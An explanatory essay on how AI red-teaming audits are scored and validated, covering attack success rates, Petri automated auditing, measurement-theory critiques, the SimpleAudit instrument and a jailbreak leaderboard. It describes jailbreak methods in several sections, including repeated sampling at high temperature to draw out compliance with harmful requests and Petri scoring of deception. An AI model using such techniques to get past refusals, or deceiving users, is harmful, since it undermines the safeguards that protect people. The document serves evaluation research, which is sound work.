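# Validating AI red-teaming audits: replication, transfer between models, and the stability of category scores

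## What a red-teaming audit reports and what can be checked

AI red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how it misbehaves. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" played the enemy, and it reached AI through computer security, where red teams try to break into a client's network. The term is now used more loosely. At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, participants acknowledged that the field has no best practices for red-teaming. The testers may be people, AI models or both, and OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the company using all three arrangements. A red-teaming audit is a red-teaming exercise that ends in a report, which lists the failures found and often gives an attack success rate for each kind of harm.

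Audit reports are gaining practical importance. In late September 2026, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the test settings. Readers of an audit report therefore have reason to ask which of its statements someone else could check, and how.

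### From scenario to score

In an invented example, a museum hires a team to audit its visitor chatbot, which is the target. The museum worries that the chatbot will give away free tickets, make up facts about the exhibits, and flatter visitors by agreeing with whatever they say about art. For each worry, the team writes 20 scenarios, such as "a visitor insists that a labelled copy is the original". An auditor, who may be a person or an AI model, plays the visitor in a conversation with the target, pressing where it seems likely to fail. The record of the conversation is the transcript. A judge (a person, a fixed rule or another AI model) then compares the transcript with a written rubric and returns a verdict on whether the target failed.

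Suppose the judge finds failures in 4 of the 20 ticket conversations, 2 of the 20 about facts and 9 of the 20 about flattery. The category scores are then 20%, 10% and 45%, and the overall score is 25% (15 failures in 60 conversations). When the scenarios are attacks with harmful goals, such a percentage is called an attack success rate, meaning the share of goals for which the judge counted an attack as successful. The rate depends on the stated rule for counting attempts, and a team that allows ten tries at each goal will usually report a higher rate than a team that allows one.

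The overall score also depends on how many scenarios the team writes about each worry. If the team had written 40 scenarios about flattery and 10 about each of the other worries, the same chatbot with the same category scores would have failed 21 times in 60, or 35%.

Some audits grade failures by severity. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, have a judge give every scenario a grade *s* from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. For *N* scenarios they compute

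Score = 100 / (4*N*) × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ),

so that 100 is the safest possible result. They report the share of zeros separately, as the critical rate, because a high average can hide a severe failure. Five transcripts with the grades 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0 score 80. So do five with the grades 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3, although that set contains no severe failure at all.

Gautam and colleagues use "instrument" to mean everything that goes into a score except the target: the scenarios, the rubric, the auditor and judge with their instructions, the length of the conversations, the sampling settings and the number of runs. Changing any part makes a new instrument, and in their view scores from different instruments are not directly comparable.

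### Three kinds of claim

The museum's report might contain three claims: that the chatbot gave a visitor a free ticket, that it gives in to requests for free tickets 20% of the time, and that it is safer than the chatbot it replaced. A sceptic would have to check each claim differently.

To check the free-ticket failure, the sceptic reads the transcript, decides whether the judge was right, and asks the team to reproduce the failure on the same version of the chatbot. One confirmed case is enough to show that the chatbot can fail this way, so the size of the audit hardly matters, but it matters a good deal if the team found nothing. CSET says that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and advises treating results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) similarly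 treats a reproduced failure as direct evidence that a system can produce the output. A clean result, meaning an audit in which no failure appeared, is almost no evidence that the system can't, however many prompts the testers used. It can still be good evidence about how often a failure happens, provided the failure is common enough for its absence to be surprising.

The 20% failure rate is harder to establish. The statement that the judge found 4 failures in 20 conversations covers only those conversations, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls such a statement descriptive. A general failure rate is an inferential claim because it extends to a wider population of conversations. The true rate in that population is the estimand, the quantity the score is meant to estimate. With 4 failures in 20, a standard 95% confidence interval runs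 from about 8% to about 42%, so the museum has learned little more than that the failure happens sometimes but not always.

More conversations would narrow the interval, but they would not show whether the team's invented visitors resemble real ones, or real troublemakers. Kaur points out that the same model can have different harm rates depending on the procedure for drawing out failures, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and how) and the way the testers sample. To check a rate, the sceptic needs a written account of all of these as well as the count of failures.

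Chouldechova and colleagues call the claim that one system is safer than another evaluative, because it adds a judgement about what "safer" means. They draw an analogy with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Nobody would accept that comparison if the researchers had counted survival after two years for one group and after three years for the other. They argue that red-teaming studies commonly make this sort of mistake, and they set out conditions that a sound comparison must meet.

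A fair comparison of the two museum chatbots would at least require the same scenarios, auditor and judge. Even then, which chatbot looks safer may depend on how many scenarios of each kind the audit includes. Suppose the old chatbot fails in 50% of the scenarios about tickets, 10% of those about facts and 30% of those about flattery. With 20 scenarios of each kind, its overall failure rate is 30% and the new chatbot's is 25%. With 40 scenarios about flattery and 10 of each other kind, the old chatbot's rate is still 30%, but the new one's is 35%. The ranking reverses even though neither chatbot has changed and there is no sampling error. The sceptic therefore has to ask which failures matter most to the museum before using the overall scores to compare the chatbots.

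### Ways of checking a result

Checks on an audit differ in what they hold fixed.

Re-scoring means having the same judge or a different one score the stored transcripts again, without querying the target. It takes few resources, but it tests only the verdicts.

A re-run repeats the audit with the same instrument on the same target. AI models usually word their answers differently each time, so the conversations are new and the re-run shows how much the score varies by chance. A re-run requires the same version of the target, which may no longer be available because developers update their models.

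In an independent replication, a different team tests the same claim with its own implementation or its own attacks. Agreement is then stronger evidence for the claim, because the two teams are less likely to share a mistake.

A cross-model check applies the same attacks or the same instrument to a different model. If an attack that worked on one model fails on another, the tester learns something about the second model, but the failure doesn't invalidate the original finding.

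Interpreting any of these properly requires distinguishing reliability from validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result, and validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately absurd example in which a team defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A program that searches for the word is perfectly reliable because it returns the same verdict on the same transcript every time, but its verdicts are worthless as a measure of safety, however often the scoring is repeated.

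### Petri, an automated auditing tool

In much current work, AI models act as auditor and judge. A widely used public tool for this is Petri, which the AI developer Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) explains that the tool was built because researchers who test by hand must construct an environment, run the model and read long transcripts, and so can cover only a handful of behaviours.

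A Petri audit starts from a seed instruction, a short text in ordinary language that describes a situation and what to look for in it. For example, a researcher might test whether a model will knowingly endorse a user's bad idea when the user claims expertise. The auditor model turns the seed into a simulation by inventing the user, writing the target's system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), creating tools such as web search or email, and making up their results. According to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation of the current version, the auditor can roll back an unproductive line of conversation and try another, for up to 30 turns by default.

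The judge model then reads the transcript, including branches the auditor abandoned, and scores it from 1 to 10 on several dozen dimensions. It gives written reasons for each score, citing particular messages. Most dimensions describe bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user. A few describe good behaviour, such as "admirable", and others concern the audit itself, such as how realistic the scenario was.

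For the launch, Anthropic ran 111 seeds against 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and as judge. Each target went through 555 conversations and received 2,775 sets of scores. The number of score sets overstates the amount of evidence, because the five judges scored the same conversations, which all started from the same 111 seeds. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic also checked reliability by having the same judge score each transcript twice. The two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

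Petri's developers cautioned that its overall scores are "rarely useful in absolute terms", though they consider the differences between models generally informative. They explain that each score averages over all the seeds, many of which are not designed to draw out the behaviour in question. A deception score of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 therefore does not mean that a model deceives one user in ten. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds that the proportion of seeds that could plausibly draw out the behaviour is "largely arbitrary". The museum's team had the same problem when extra flattery scenarios raised the overall score from 25% to 35%.

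Comparing two models on identical seeds removes much of this difficulty, since both face the same mixture, but a dimension such as deception covers many kinds of situation, and the two models may be weak in different ones. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to keep the rubric fixed across a comparison and to look first at the dimensions that concern the audit itself. If the auditor failed to set up a coherent scenario, the target's other scores reflect noise.

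Anthropic nevertheless uses Petri to compare models. In its report on version 2.0, which used 181 seeds, two auditors and three judges, the strongest results went to GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, so that people will see Petri's results as neutral. Version 3 separates the auditor and the target into components that users can adjust independently, and an add-on called Dish lets them test a model inside the software that surrounds it in real use. By May 2026, Meridian Labs' change log had reached version 3.0.9, and the default set had grown from 111 seeds at launch to more than 170, and from 36 dimensions to 38. Default Petri scores from 2025 and 2026 therefore come from different versions of the test.

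Petri's original purpose was to find failures, and Anthropic wrote at the launch that it was "not primarily built to be a benchmark". Others have since extended it to measure how often a behaviour occurs. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) describe these extensions in *Audit tools of the trade* and warn, from their own experiments with Petri, that the measured rate is highly sensitive to configuration. Meridian Labs directs researchers who want to measure a single behaviour reproducibly to a companion tool, Petri Bloom. OpenAI divides the work similarly, as it describes in *How we measure alignment*. Auditor agents search for ways a model might misbehave, and when they expose a gap in the existing tests, the company validates the findings and builds fixed tests from them to compare models.

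Researchers disagree about how much such comparisons can support. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that differences in attack success rate are often poor evidence of which system is safer, because the rates estimate different things or measure them badly. Gautam and colleagues think a fixed instrument can compare systems once the instrument itself has passed tests, but only for the configuration tested. Kaur thinks the useful question is how far a result should change anyone's belief, which testers can calculate before they run the audit.

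## The view that success rates seldom support comparisons

In a position paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, Chouldechova and her colleagues at Microsoft argue that attack success rates often can't support the claims researchers base on them, even when the arithmetic is correct and the samples are large. Red-teaming began as a way to learn how systems fail, but researchers now routinely use it to produce numbers for ranking them. Most of the paper's examples concern jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers cite success rates as evidence that one model is safer than another, that a safeguard works, or that a new jailbreak is more effective than older ones.

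### What a success rate is meant to estimate

The argument rests on measurement theory, which social scientists developed to measure contested concepts such as democracy or intelligence. A political scientist scoring countries on democracy must first choose one definition among many, then devise a scoring procedure that follows it. Chouldechova and colleagues think red-teamers tend to skip the definition and go straight from a loose notion of "safety" to a list of prompts and a judge.

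They propose that testers first write down a threat model with three parts. The success criterion defines which responses count as failures. The goal distribution covers which harmful goals matter and how often each should come up. The conditions cover what the attackers know and can do, including whether they can practise on the target itself or must develop their attacks on another model.

For the museum's chatbot, the criterion might be that it issues a valid ticket without payment. The goal distribution might be all the attempts to get a free ticket that the museum expects in a year. The conditions might be that each visitor can send ten messages and has never seen the chatbot's instructions.

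Once the tester adds a rule for counting attempts, the threat model defines the estimand. In the simplest case, where the attacker gets one response per goal, the estimand is

α = Pr[*s*(*R*, *G*) = 1],

where *G* is a goal picked at random from the goal distribution, *R* is the system's response, and *s* equals 1 if the response meets the success criterion. No audit observes α directly. The tester has a finite list of prompts instead of the goal distribution and a fallible judge instead of the criterion, and the attack success rate is the estimate that results.

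Two success rates support a comparison if they meet two conditions, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence requires that a difference between the estimands would bear on the claim. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. If either condition fails, the rates don't support the comparison, even if their confidence intervals are narrow.

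### One response against 392

The paper's main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation and compared it with an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG.

For GCG, the researchers ran a long search on each harmful prompt, then generated one response and judged it. For Generation Exploitation, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings of the model, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and they judged only that one. The 31% therefore estimates how often a single response succeeds, while the 89% roughly estimates how often at least one response in 392 does.

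If every attempt at a goal has the same probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and 392 attempts, that is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

A request that the model complies with once in a hundred tries thus has a 1% chance of counting as a success under GCG's rule and a 98% chance under Generation Exploitation's rule, which allows 392 attempts. If the model complies only once in a thousand tries, the chance over 392 attempts is still about 32%. Chouldechova and colleagues say that the published figures can't show which method is better, and that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the attacks it produces at intermediate steps of its search.

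Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova's team collected 49 responses to each of the study's 100 prompts at every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

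A hypothetical example shows how raising the temperature can leave the success rate unchanged with one response per request but increase it with 49, if a request counts as a success when any response complies. Suppose that at a low temperature a model always complies with two of ten harmful requests and never with the other eight. The success rate is 20% with either one response per request or 49. At a high temperature, the same model complies with each of the ten requests one time in five. One response per request still gives 20% on average, but 49 give practically 100%. Two models could differ in the same way, and a tester who allowed one attempt per request would call them equally safe. On the smaller 7B version of Llama 2, single-response success rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings themselves probably mattered there too.

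The number of attempts is only one of the things that vary. Chouldechova and colleagues list six different quantities that go by the name of attack success rate. Suppose a team tries three attacks once each on ten goals. Attack A succeeds on goals 1 to 5, attack B on goals 4 to 7, and attack C on goals 8 and 9. The team could truthfully report any of these rates:

| What the team counts | Successes | Rate |
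|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 11 of 30 attempts | 37% |
| Goals on which the best single attack succeeds | 5 of 10 goals | 50% |
| Goals on which at least one attack succeeds | 9 of 10 goals | 90% |

The phrase "attack success rate" seems to describe the 37% figure, but published rates usually count goals. The developers of a jailbreak called GPTFuzzer use "Top-1" for the kind of rate that is 50% here, whereas Junjie Chu and colleagues, in a 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreaks, use it for the kind that is 90%. Some teams also choose the best attack using the same goals for which they report its rate, which inflates the rate.

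### Repeating the question as a baseline

Chu and colleagues gave each jailbreak about 50 tries per prompt, but gave their baseline, the same prompts without a jailbreak, one try. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries per prompt on Llama 2 7B Chat, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the 160 prompts. Chu's team had reported 31% for the one-try baseline on that model, 88% for the best jailbreak and less than 60% for most of the others. On these figures, repeating the plain prompt 50 times would outperform most of the jailbreaks in the study.

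The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges. Chouldechova's team also set the temperature to 2.0, which is far higher than usual, and many of the prompts were fairly harmless. The 83% shows how the way attempts are counted can affect a success rate, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how current models behave. Chouldechova's team concludes that anyone who reports a new jailbreak's best result from many attempts should show that it beats the best result from the same number of plain requests.

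Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 harmful requests to the same Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a common program for running models, at least one response succeeded for 50% of the requests, according to a judge model that rated how specific and convincing the responses were. The figure was 100% with a cruder judge that only checked for refusal phrases. Some responses were incoherent, so part of the apparent gain from repetition can be gibberish that a judge mistakes for compliance. One author's informal reading gave about 42%, so the effect is probably real, though smaller than the cruder judge's figure.

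Giving two attacks the same number of attempts makes a comparison fairer, but which attack does better may depend on that number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The jailbreak that did worse with one attempt was ahead when both had 15. Nguyen and colleagues saw a larger reversal on the model Vicuna. One attack led another by 64% to 32% under the original settings, but trailed by 16% to 66% when both were limited to five responses per goal. The new settings also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could run, which may explain part of the reversal.

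One solution is to report success as a curve over the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues show that testers can estimate much of that curve cheaply. They assume that some goals are easier than others and that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. From this they derive that the share of goals still unbroken shrinks as a power of the number of attempts:

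1 − ASR(*N*) ≈ (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*a*

Here ASR(*n*) is the share of goals broken within *n* attempts, and testers estimate *a* from their data. If 40% of goals break within 100 attempts and *a* is 0.4, the formula predicts that 76% will break within 1,000. If *a* is 0.1, it predicts only 52%, because more of the remaining goals are very resistant. In the team's tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on the first 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. The fitted curve applies only to the attack, model, judge and set of prompts used to produce the data.

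Both reversals concern the ranking of attacks. The evidence that counting rules reverse the ranking of models is weaker. Nguyen's team found Vicuna the most vulnerable of three models under every judge they tried, and they say their results show no reversal among models. Such reversals are arithmetically possible, but these experiments don't show how common they are.

### Prompts that break no rule

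Two success rates with the same counting rule can still mislead if the prompts don't represent the harm in question. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation, based on the usage policies of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Even with no jailbreak, attack success rates ranged from 31% to 52% across the models and reached 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content. These rates mean that either the models were remarkably unsafe or many of the prompts weren't harmful.

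Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and concluded that answering many of them would not violate the policies under any reasonable interpretation. The adult-content prompts include a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work.

The team published a prompt-by-prompt assessment for one category, political activities. OpenAI's policy at the time forbade users to "perform or facilitate" political campaigning, including producing campaign materials for specific demographic groups. The team judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one of the ten prompts, would clearly not violate it for two, and would be borderline for the other seven. Many of the prompts are questions about whether the model can do something, and they leave out the details it would need to do it. In response to a request for policy proposals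 for an unnamed candidate, Meta's Llama 3 model asked for more information. Llama 3 refused the one request that would have clearly violated the policy, which was to explain how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as striking given OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova's team calls that conclusion misleading. The verdicts on the ten prompts are one team's opinion, and a reader who thinks that general advice "facilitates" a campaign would count more violations. But if most of a category's ten prompts are open to dispute, its score depends heavily on how the judge rules on them.

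Prompt choice also affects comparisons between categories. Testers have no established way to make their prompts about cybercrime as difficult as their prompts about harassment. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. A model may fail more often on cybercrime only because those prompts were harder to handle safely. They accept the comparison when the prompts in each category reflect the harmful requests that real users make. The scores then show which failure is more common in use, but not that the model is more vulnerable to one risk in any absolute sense.

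A score can also combine several different tendencies. HarmBench is a public set of harmful requests and one of the five benchmarks that HELM Safety averages into a single safety score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tests whether one underlying trait, a tendency to decline harmful requests, explains the pattern of responses to HarmBench across a pool of models. It finds that no single trait does, so a model with a better overall score needn't have more of any one quality. The study covers a fixed benchmark, but an audit that averages over many kinds of attack faces the same risk.

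Valid measurement also requires a judge whose error rates are similar for every system, since otherwise the judge's mistakes alone can make one system look safer.

### Red-teaming as a search for failures

Some critics object more broadly that red-teaming is a search method, and that search results are a poor basis for measurement. CSET says that red-teaming of language models, as currently practised, can't provide quantifiable results about the risks. It does describe red-teaming as an attempt to measure safety, so its complaint is about the state of the practice. Its suggestions include testing a model with and without its safeguards, and calculating how much a successful prompt has to change before it works on a new version of the same model.

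Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed early red-teaming practice in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, covering six public exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover, who should do it or what a report should contain. In some exercises, testers had only 30 to 50 minutes per task and kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce, so more difficult attacks may have gone untested. Failure counts by category from such an exercise would partly reflect which harms the testers chose to test.

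Yet all six exercises found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues therefore recommend using red-teaming alongside other evaluations, and warn against treating it as a panacea. They also cite a warning from computer security that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who see it as one may share less about possible weaknesses.

The same review shows why success criteria are hard to agree on. It distinguishes "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what counts as harm, from "consentive" risks, such as leaks of private data, where they largely agree. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. Two teams could define hate speech differently and so report different rates from the same transcripts, without either making a mistake.

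Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft's red team, make a similar distinction in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, where one of the lessons is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". A benchmark makes it easy to compare models on a common dataset, but it covers only harms that someone has already defined. A red team can find new harms, and its findings can inform later benchmarks. But when it finds a prompt that produces a harmful response, it may not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to do so again.

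Red-teaming and measurement can overlap, since the same team uses automated tools to repeat attacks and estimate how often they succeed. In one exercise, it looked for bias by sending each of a set of prompts about people at work to an image generator 50 times and labelling the genders of the people in the pictures. The result was close to a measurement because the testers fixed the prompts and the number of repetitions, which a tester who improvises each attack doesn't do.

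### What a sound comparison would need

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their criticism to red-teaming that aims to produce numbers. Documented failures are still valid findings, and an open-ended search may find problems that nobody had thought to test for. An earlier workshop paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024), *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, took a stricter position on the numbers, holding that success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The later paper instead sets out when a comparison is legitimate.

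The paper advises testers to meet these conditions by writing down the threat model, defining estimands whose difference would support the intended claim, and checking that compliance with each prompt would be a failure. It also advises them to report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack, and to correct the success rates statistically where the judge's errors differ.

Running the same test on two systems doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new version of its model on data that include the test prompts, the new version may score better without being any safer. Valid comparisons also don't always require identical tests. To compare a system's toxic language in English and French, testers need a common definition of toxicity but different prompts, and perhaps different judges, for each language.

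Readers of published studies can seldom check whether the conditions hold. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the accompanying code. Reanalysis is usually impossible unless the original team kept detailed records, so Chouldechova's team had to run new experiments. If an audit team publishes the outcome of every attempt on every goal, readers can recalculate the rates under a common counting rule, but they would still have to judge whether the prompts represent the harm.

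The conditions are also hard to meet, since no finite list of prompts matches a goal distribution perfectly and no judge applies a criterion without error. Testers have to decide how much imperfection to accept in a comparison, and the framework doesn't specify a threshold.

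## The view that a fixed and tested instrument can compare systems

Many organisations must choose between AI systems before anyone has built a measure that meets the conditions Chouldechova and colleagues set out. Gautam and colleagues give the example of a Norwegian public agency that wants a language model to guide people through public services. The agency needs to know which candidate is safer in Norwegian and under Norwegian rules, and it must check again whenever a developer updates a model. No labelled safety benchmark covers this case, and NorEval, a collection of 24 Norwegian datasets for testing language models, contains nothing on safety.

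Gautam's team proposes that the agency build one instrument, keep every part of it fixed, and test it before using it to compare anything. The team's own instrument, SimpleAudit, is a free program that can run on local computers, so sensitive prompts and policies need not leave the agency. Its judge grades each conversation on the 0-to-4 severity scale described earlier. The team's tests are meant to establish that the score mainly reflects the target's behaviour rather than chance or the choice of auditor and judge. The researchers accept that passing these tests doesn't prove that the score captures real safety in Norwegian public services.

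### The claim contract

Gautam and colleagues use a "claim contract" to set out what a score can support. It pairs each permitted claim with what must stay the same and with a stronger claim that doesn't follow.

| Permitted claim | What must stay the same | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| One target scores higher than another | Every part of the instrument | Either target is safe in general |
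| The difference lies mainly in certain categories | Category definitions and the method of averaging | The audit covered every relevant hazard |
| The difference in critical rates crosses a threshold | The severity scale and the definition of a critical failure | The target complies with the law or is fit to deploy |
| The comparison depends on the judge | The transcripts, or at least the target and auditor | There is a correct verdict independent of any judge |

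The contract puts most weight on the difference between two targets' scores,

Δ = Score(*T*₁) − Score(*T*₂),

with both scores from the same instrument. If a judge is 5 points too harsh on everyone, both scores are wrong but Δ is right.

This partly meets the demand for conceptual coherence, since both scores estimate average severity on the same scenarios, with the same auditor and judge. But it also narrows the claim to that setup. An agency that cares about its own users must still decide whether the scenarios resemble what those users will ask, a judgment Gautam and colleagues leave to local experts.

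### Three tests of the instrument

The targets were three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, with about 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Each came in its ordinary safety-trained version and in a version altered to remove its tendency to refuse. The auditors and judges came from the same model family, had up to 122 billion parameters, and were always at least as large as the target. Each combination ran ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law.

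The responsiveness test measures how well the instrument can tell the safe version from the altered one. It uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run of the safe version scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered version. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every safe run scored higher than every altered run. With the largest local model as both auditor and judge, AUROC was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three sizes. Ten runs of each version make 100 possible pairs, so 0.98 is equivalent to having 98 pairs in the right order. Across all the auditors and judges that the team considered reliable, the values ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, although the 95% interval for the lowest value extends down to 0.71.

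An instrument that failed this test would be useless, but the test is fairly easy to pass. A model that has lost its refusals behaves very differently from the original, and even a crude judge that looked for refusal phrases would probably tell them apart. Buyers usually have to choose between models that both refuse most harmful requests, which is harder.

The target-sensitivity test asks whether scores vary mainly because the targets differ. The team fitted a statistical model that explains each score by its target, auditor and judge, and reported a partial η² for each factor:

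partial η² = SS(factor) / (SS(factor) + SS(residual))

SS, the sum of squares, is the amount of variation that a factor accounts for, and the residual is the variation that none of the three factors accounts for. Partial η² was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These add up to more than 1 because each has its own denominator, so they aren't shares of one total. If the residual is scaled to 100 to make them easier to compare, the target accounts for about 107, the auditor for 40 and the judge for 33.

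The altered versions may exaggerate the differences between targets. When the team repeated the analysis with only the safe versions, the target still had the largest effect, at 0.86, but the auditor's rose to 0.73 and the judge's to 0.69. On the earlier scale, with the residual at 100, these effects are roughly 610 for the target and 500 for the auditor and judge together. Among safety-trained models, the choice of auditor and judge affected the score almost as much as the choice of target. This supports the contract's ban on comparing scores from different instruments.

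The analysis's statistical model also has no term for an auditor that is harder on one target than on another. This matters to a buyer because such an auditor can reverse a comparison, whereas one that lowers every target's score by 10 points doesn't affect the comparison. Gautam and colleagues think that judges differ mostly in general strictness, which cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and that differences between auditors don't cancel in the same way. They haven't measured how much of the judges' share cancels.

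The team tested reproducibility by checking whether scores stabilized as they added runs. For safe targets, the score from a single run differed from the ten-run average by an average of 8.3 points, and the score from nine runs differed by 0.9 points. The team concludes that a ten-run score is stable to within about one point.

That conclusion is too generous, because the nine runs are the same ten runs with one left out. If *m* is the ten-run average and *x* is the omitted run, the nine-run average differs from *m* by

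(10*m* − *x*)/9 − *m* = (*m* − *x*)/9.

The nine-run deviation is therefore always one ninth of the single-run deviation, however much the instrument's scores vary, and 8.3 divided by 9 is 0.9. The distance between a new ten-run average and the long-run average matters more. If the runs are roughly normally distributed, a single-run deviation of 8.3 implies a typical error of nearly 3 points for a ten-run average.

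The instrument can still detect moderate differences. When the team later compared Norwegian models on 36 scenarios, the larger models' scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points across runs. With ten runs per model, a difference of more than about 4 points would be unlikely to arise by chance, and most of the differences the team reported between models of the same size were larger than that.

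All these figures hold the scenarios fixed. The researchers say that measuring the effect of changing the scenarios would have required many more scenario sets and more computing power than they had. Another of their experiments suggests that this effect can be large. The smallest Qwen model outscored a Gemma model of the same size by an average of 6 points across four Norwegian sets, but by 60 points across three English ones.

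### When the auditor is too strong

Gautam and colleagues found that the strongest available auditor, which a red team wants when looking for failures, is the wrong choice for comparing systems. When they used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the auditor, the scores of the safety-trained targets fell into a narrow band.

An exam that every student fails can't show which students are better, and an auditor that is too strong or too weak has the same problem. Suppose a moderately persistent auditor gets free tickets in 50% of conversations with the museum's old chatbot and 20% with the new one. A relentless auditor might succeed in 98% of conversations with the old chatbot and 97% with the new one, and a feeble auditor in 2% and 1%. Only the moderate auditor reveals much of a difference. The team therefore recommends matching the auditor's ability to that of the targets.

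Even a smaller increase in auditor strength made the safe and altered versions harder to tell apart. With the 35-billion-parameter model as judge, replacing an auditor of the same size with the 122-billion-parameter one reduced the AUROC for the smallest target from 0.97 to 0.89. The stronger auditor lowered the safe version's scores towards those of the altered version, which were already near the bottom.

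The collapse may be a finding as well as the loss of information that Gautam and colleagues describe. If GPT-5 can make all of these small models fail, none of them offers much protection against an equally capable attacker, and a buyer who expects such attackers should know that. In Chouldechova's terms, changing the auditor changes the conditions of the threat model, and so changes the estimand. An audit team can therefore widen or narrow the gap between systems by its choice of auditor. SimpleAudit asks users to name the auditor with every score, so that a critic can run the same scenarios with a stronger auditor and publish the result.

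### Petri under the same tests

The team also applied the tests to Petri 2.0, using the same scenarios and local models. It asked only whether at least one of Petri's 38 dimensions could serve as a comparative score, and the "concerning" dimension passed. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 for every target size and every reliable pair of auditor and judge. The target was the largest source of variation. The scores changed little by the tenth run, though the evidence for this stability has the same weakness as SimpleAudit's.

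Other dimensions failed for different reasons. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behavior" depended mainly on the target, but they didn't separate the safe versions from the altered ones; the AUROC was only 0.39 for the middle size. Scores for "admirable" depended at least as much on the judge as on the target. Thirteen dimensions never registered anything in these scenarios.

The failures are reassuring, since tests that approved every scale would not separate good scales from bad ones. But with 38 candidates, some dimensions may have passed by chance, so anyone who chooses a dimension because it passed should confirm the result on new runs. Gautam and colleagues also suggest checking the tests themselves by applying them to deliberately bad instruments and by comparing the results with human judgement.

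### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, uses a different kind of fixed instrument, in which every target faces the same prepared attacks and no auditor improvises. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used this method in July 2026 to compare the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

The 1,500 attacks combined 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests in each.

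An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, or 54 of the 72. This definition avoids the problem with counting the best of 392 responses, because one attack must work on many requests, so many attempts at a single request aren't enough. To save money, the team first tried every attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on the full 72.

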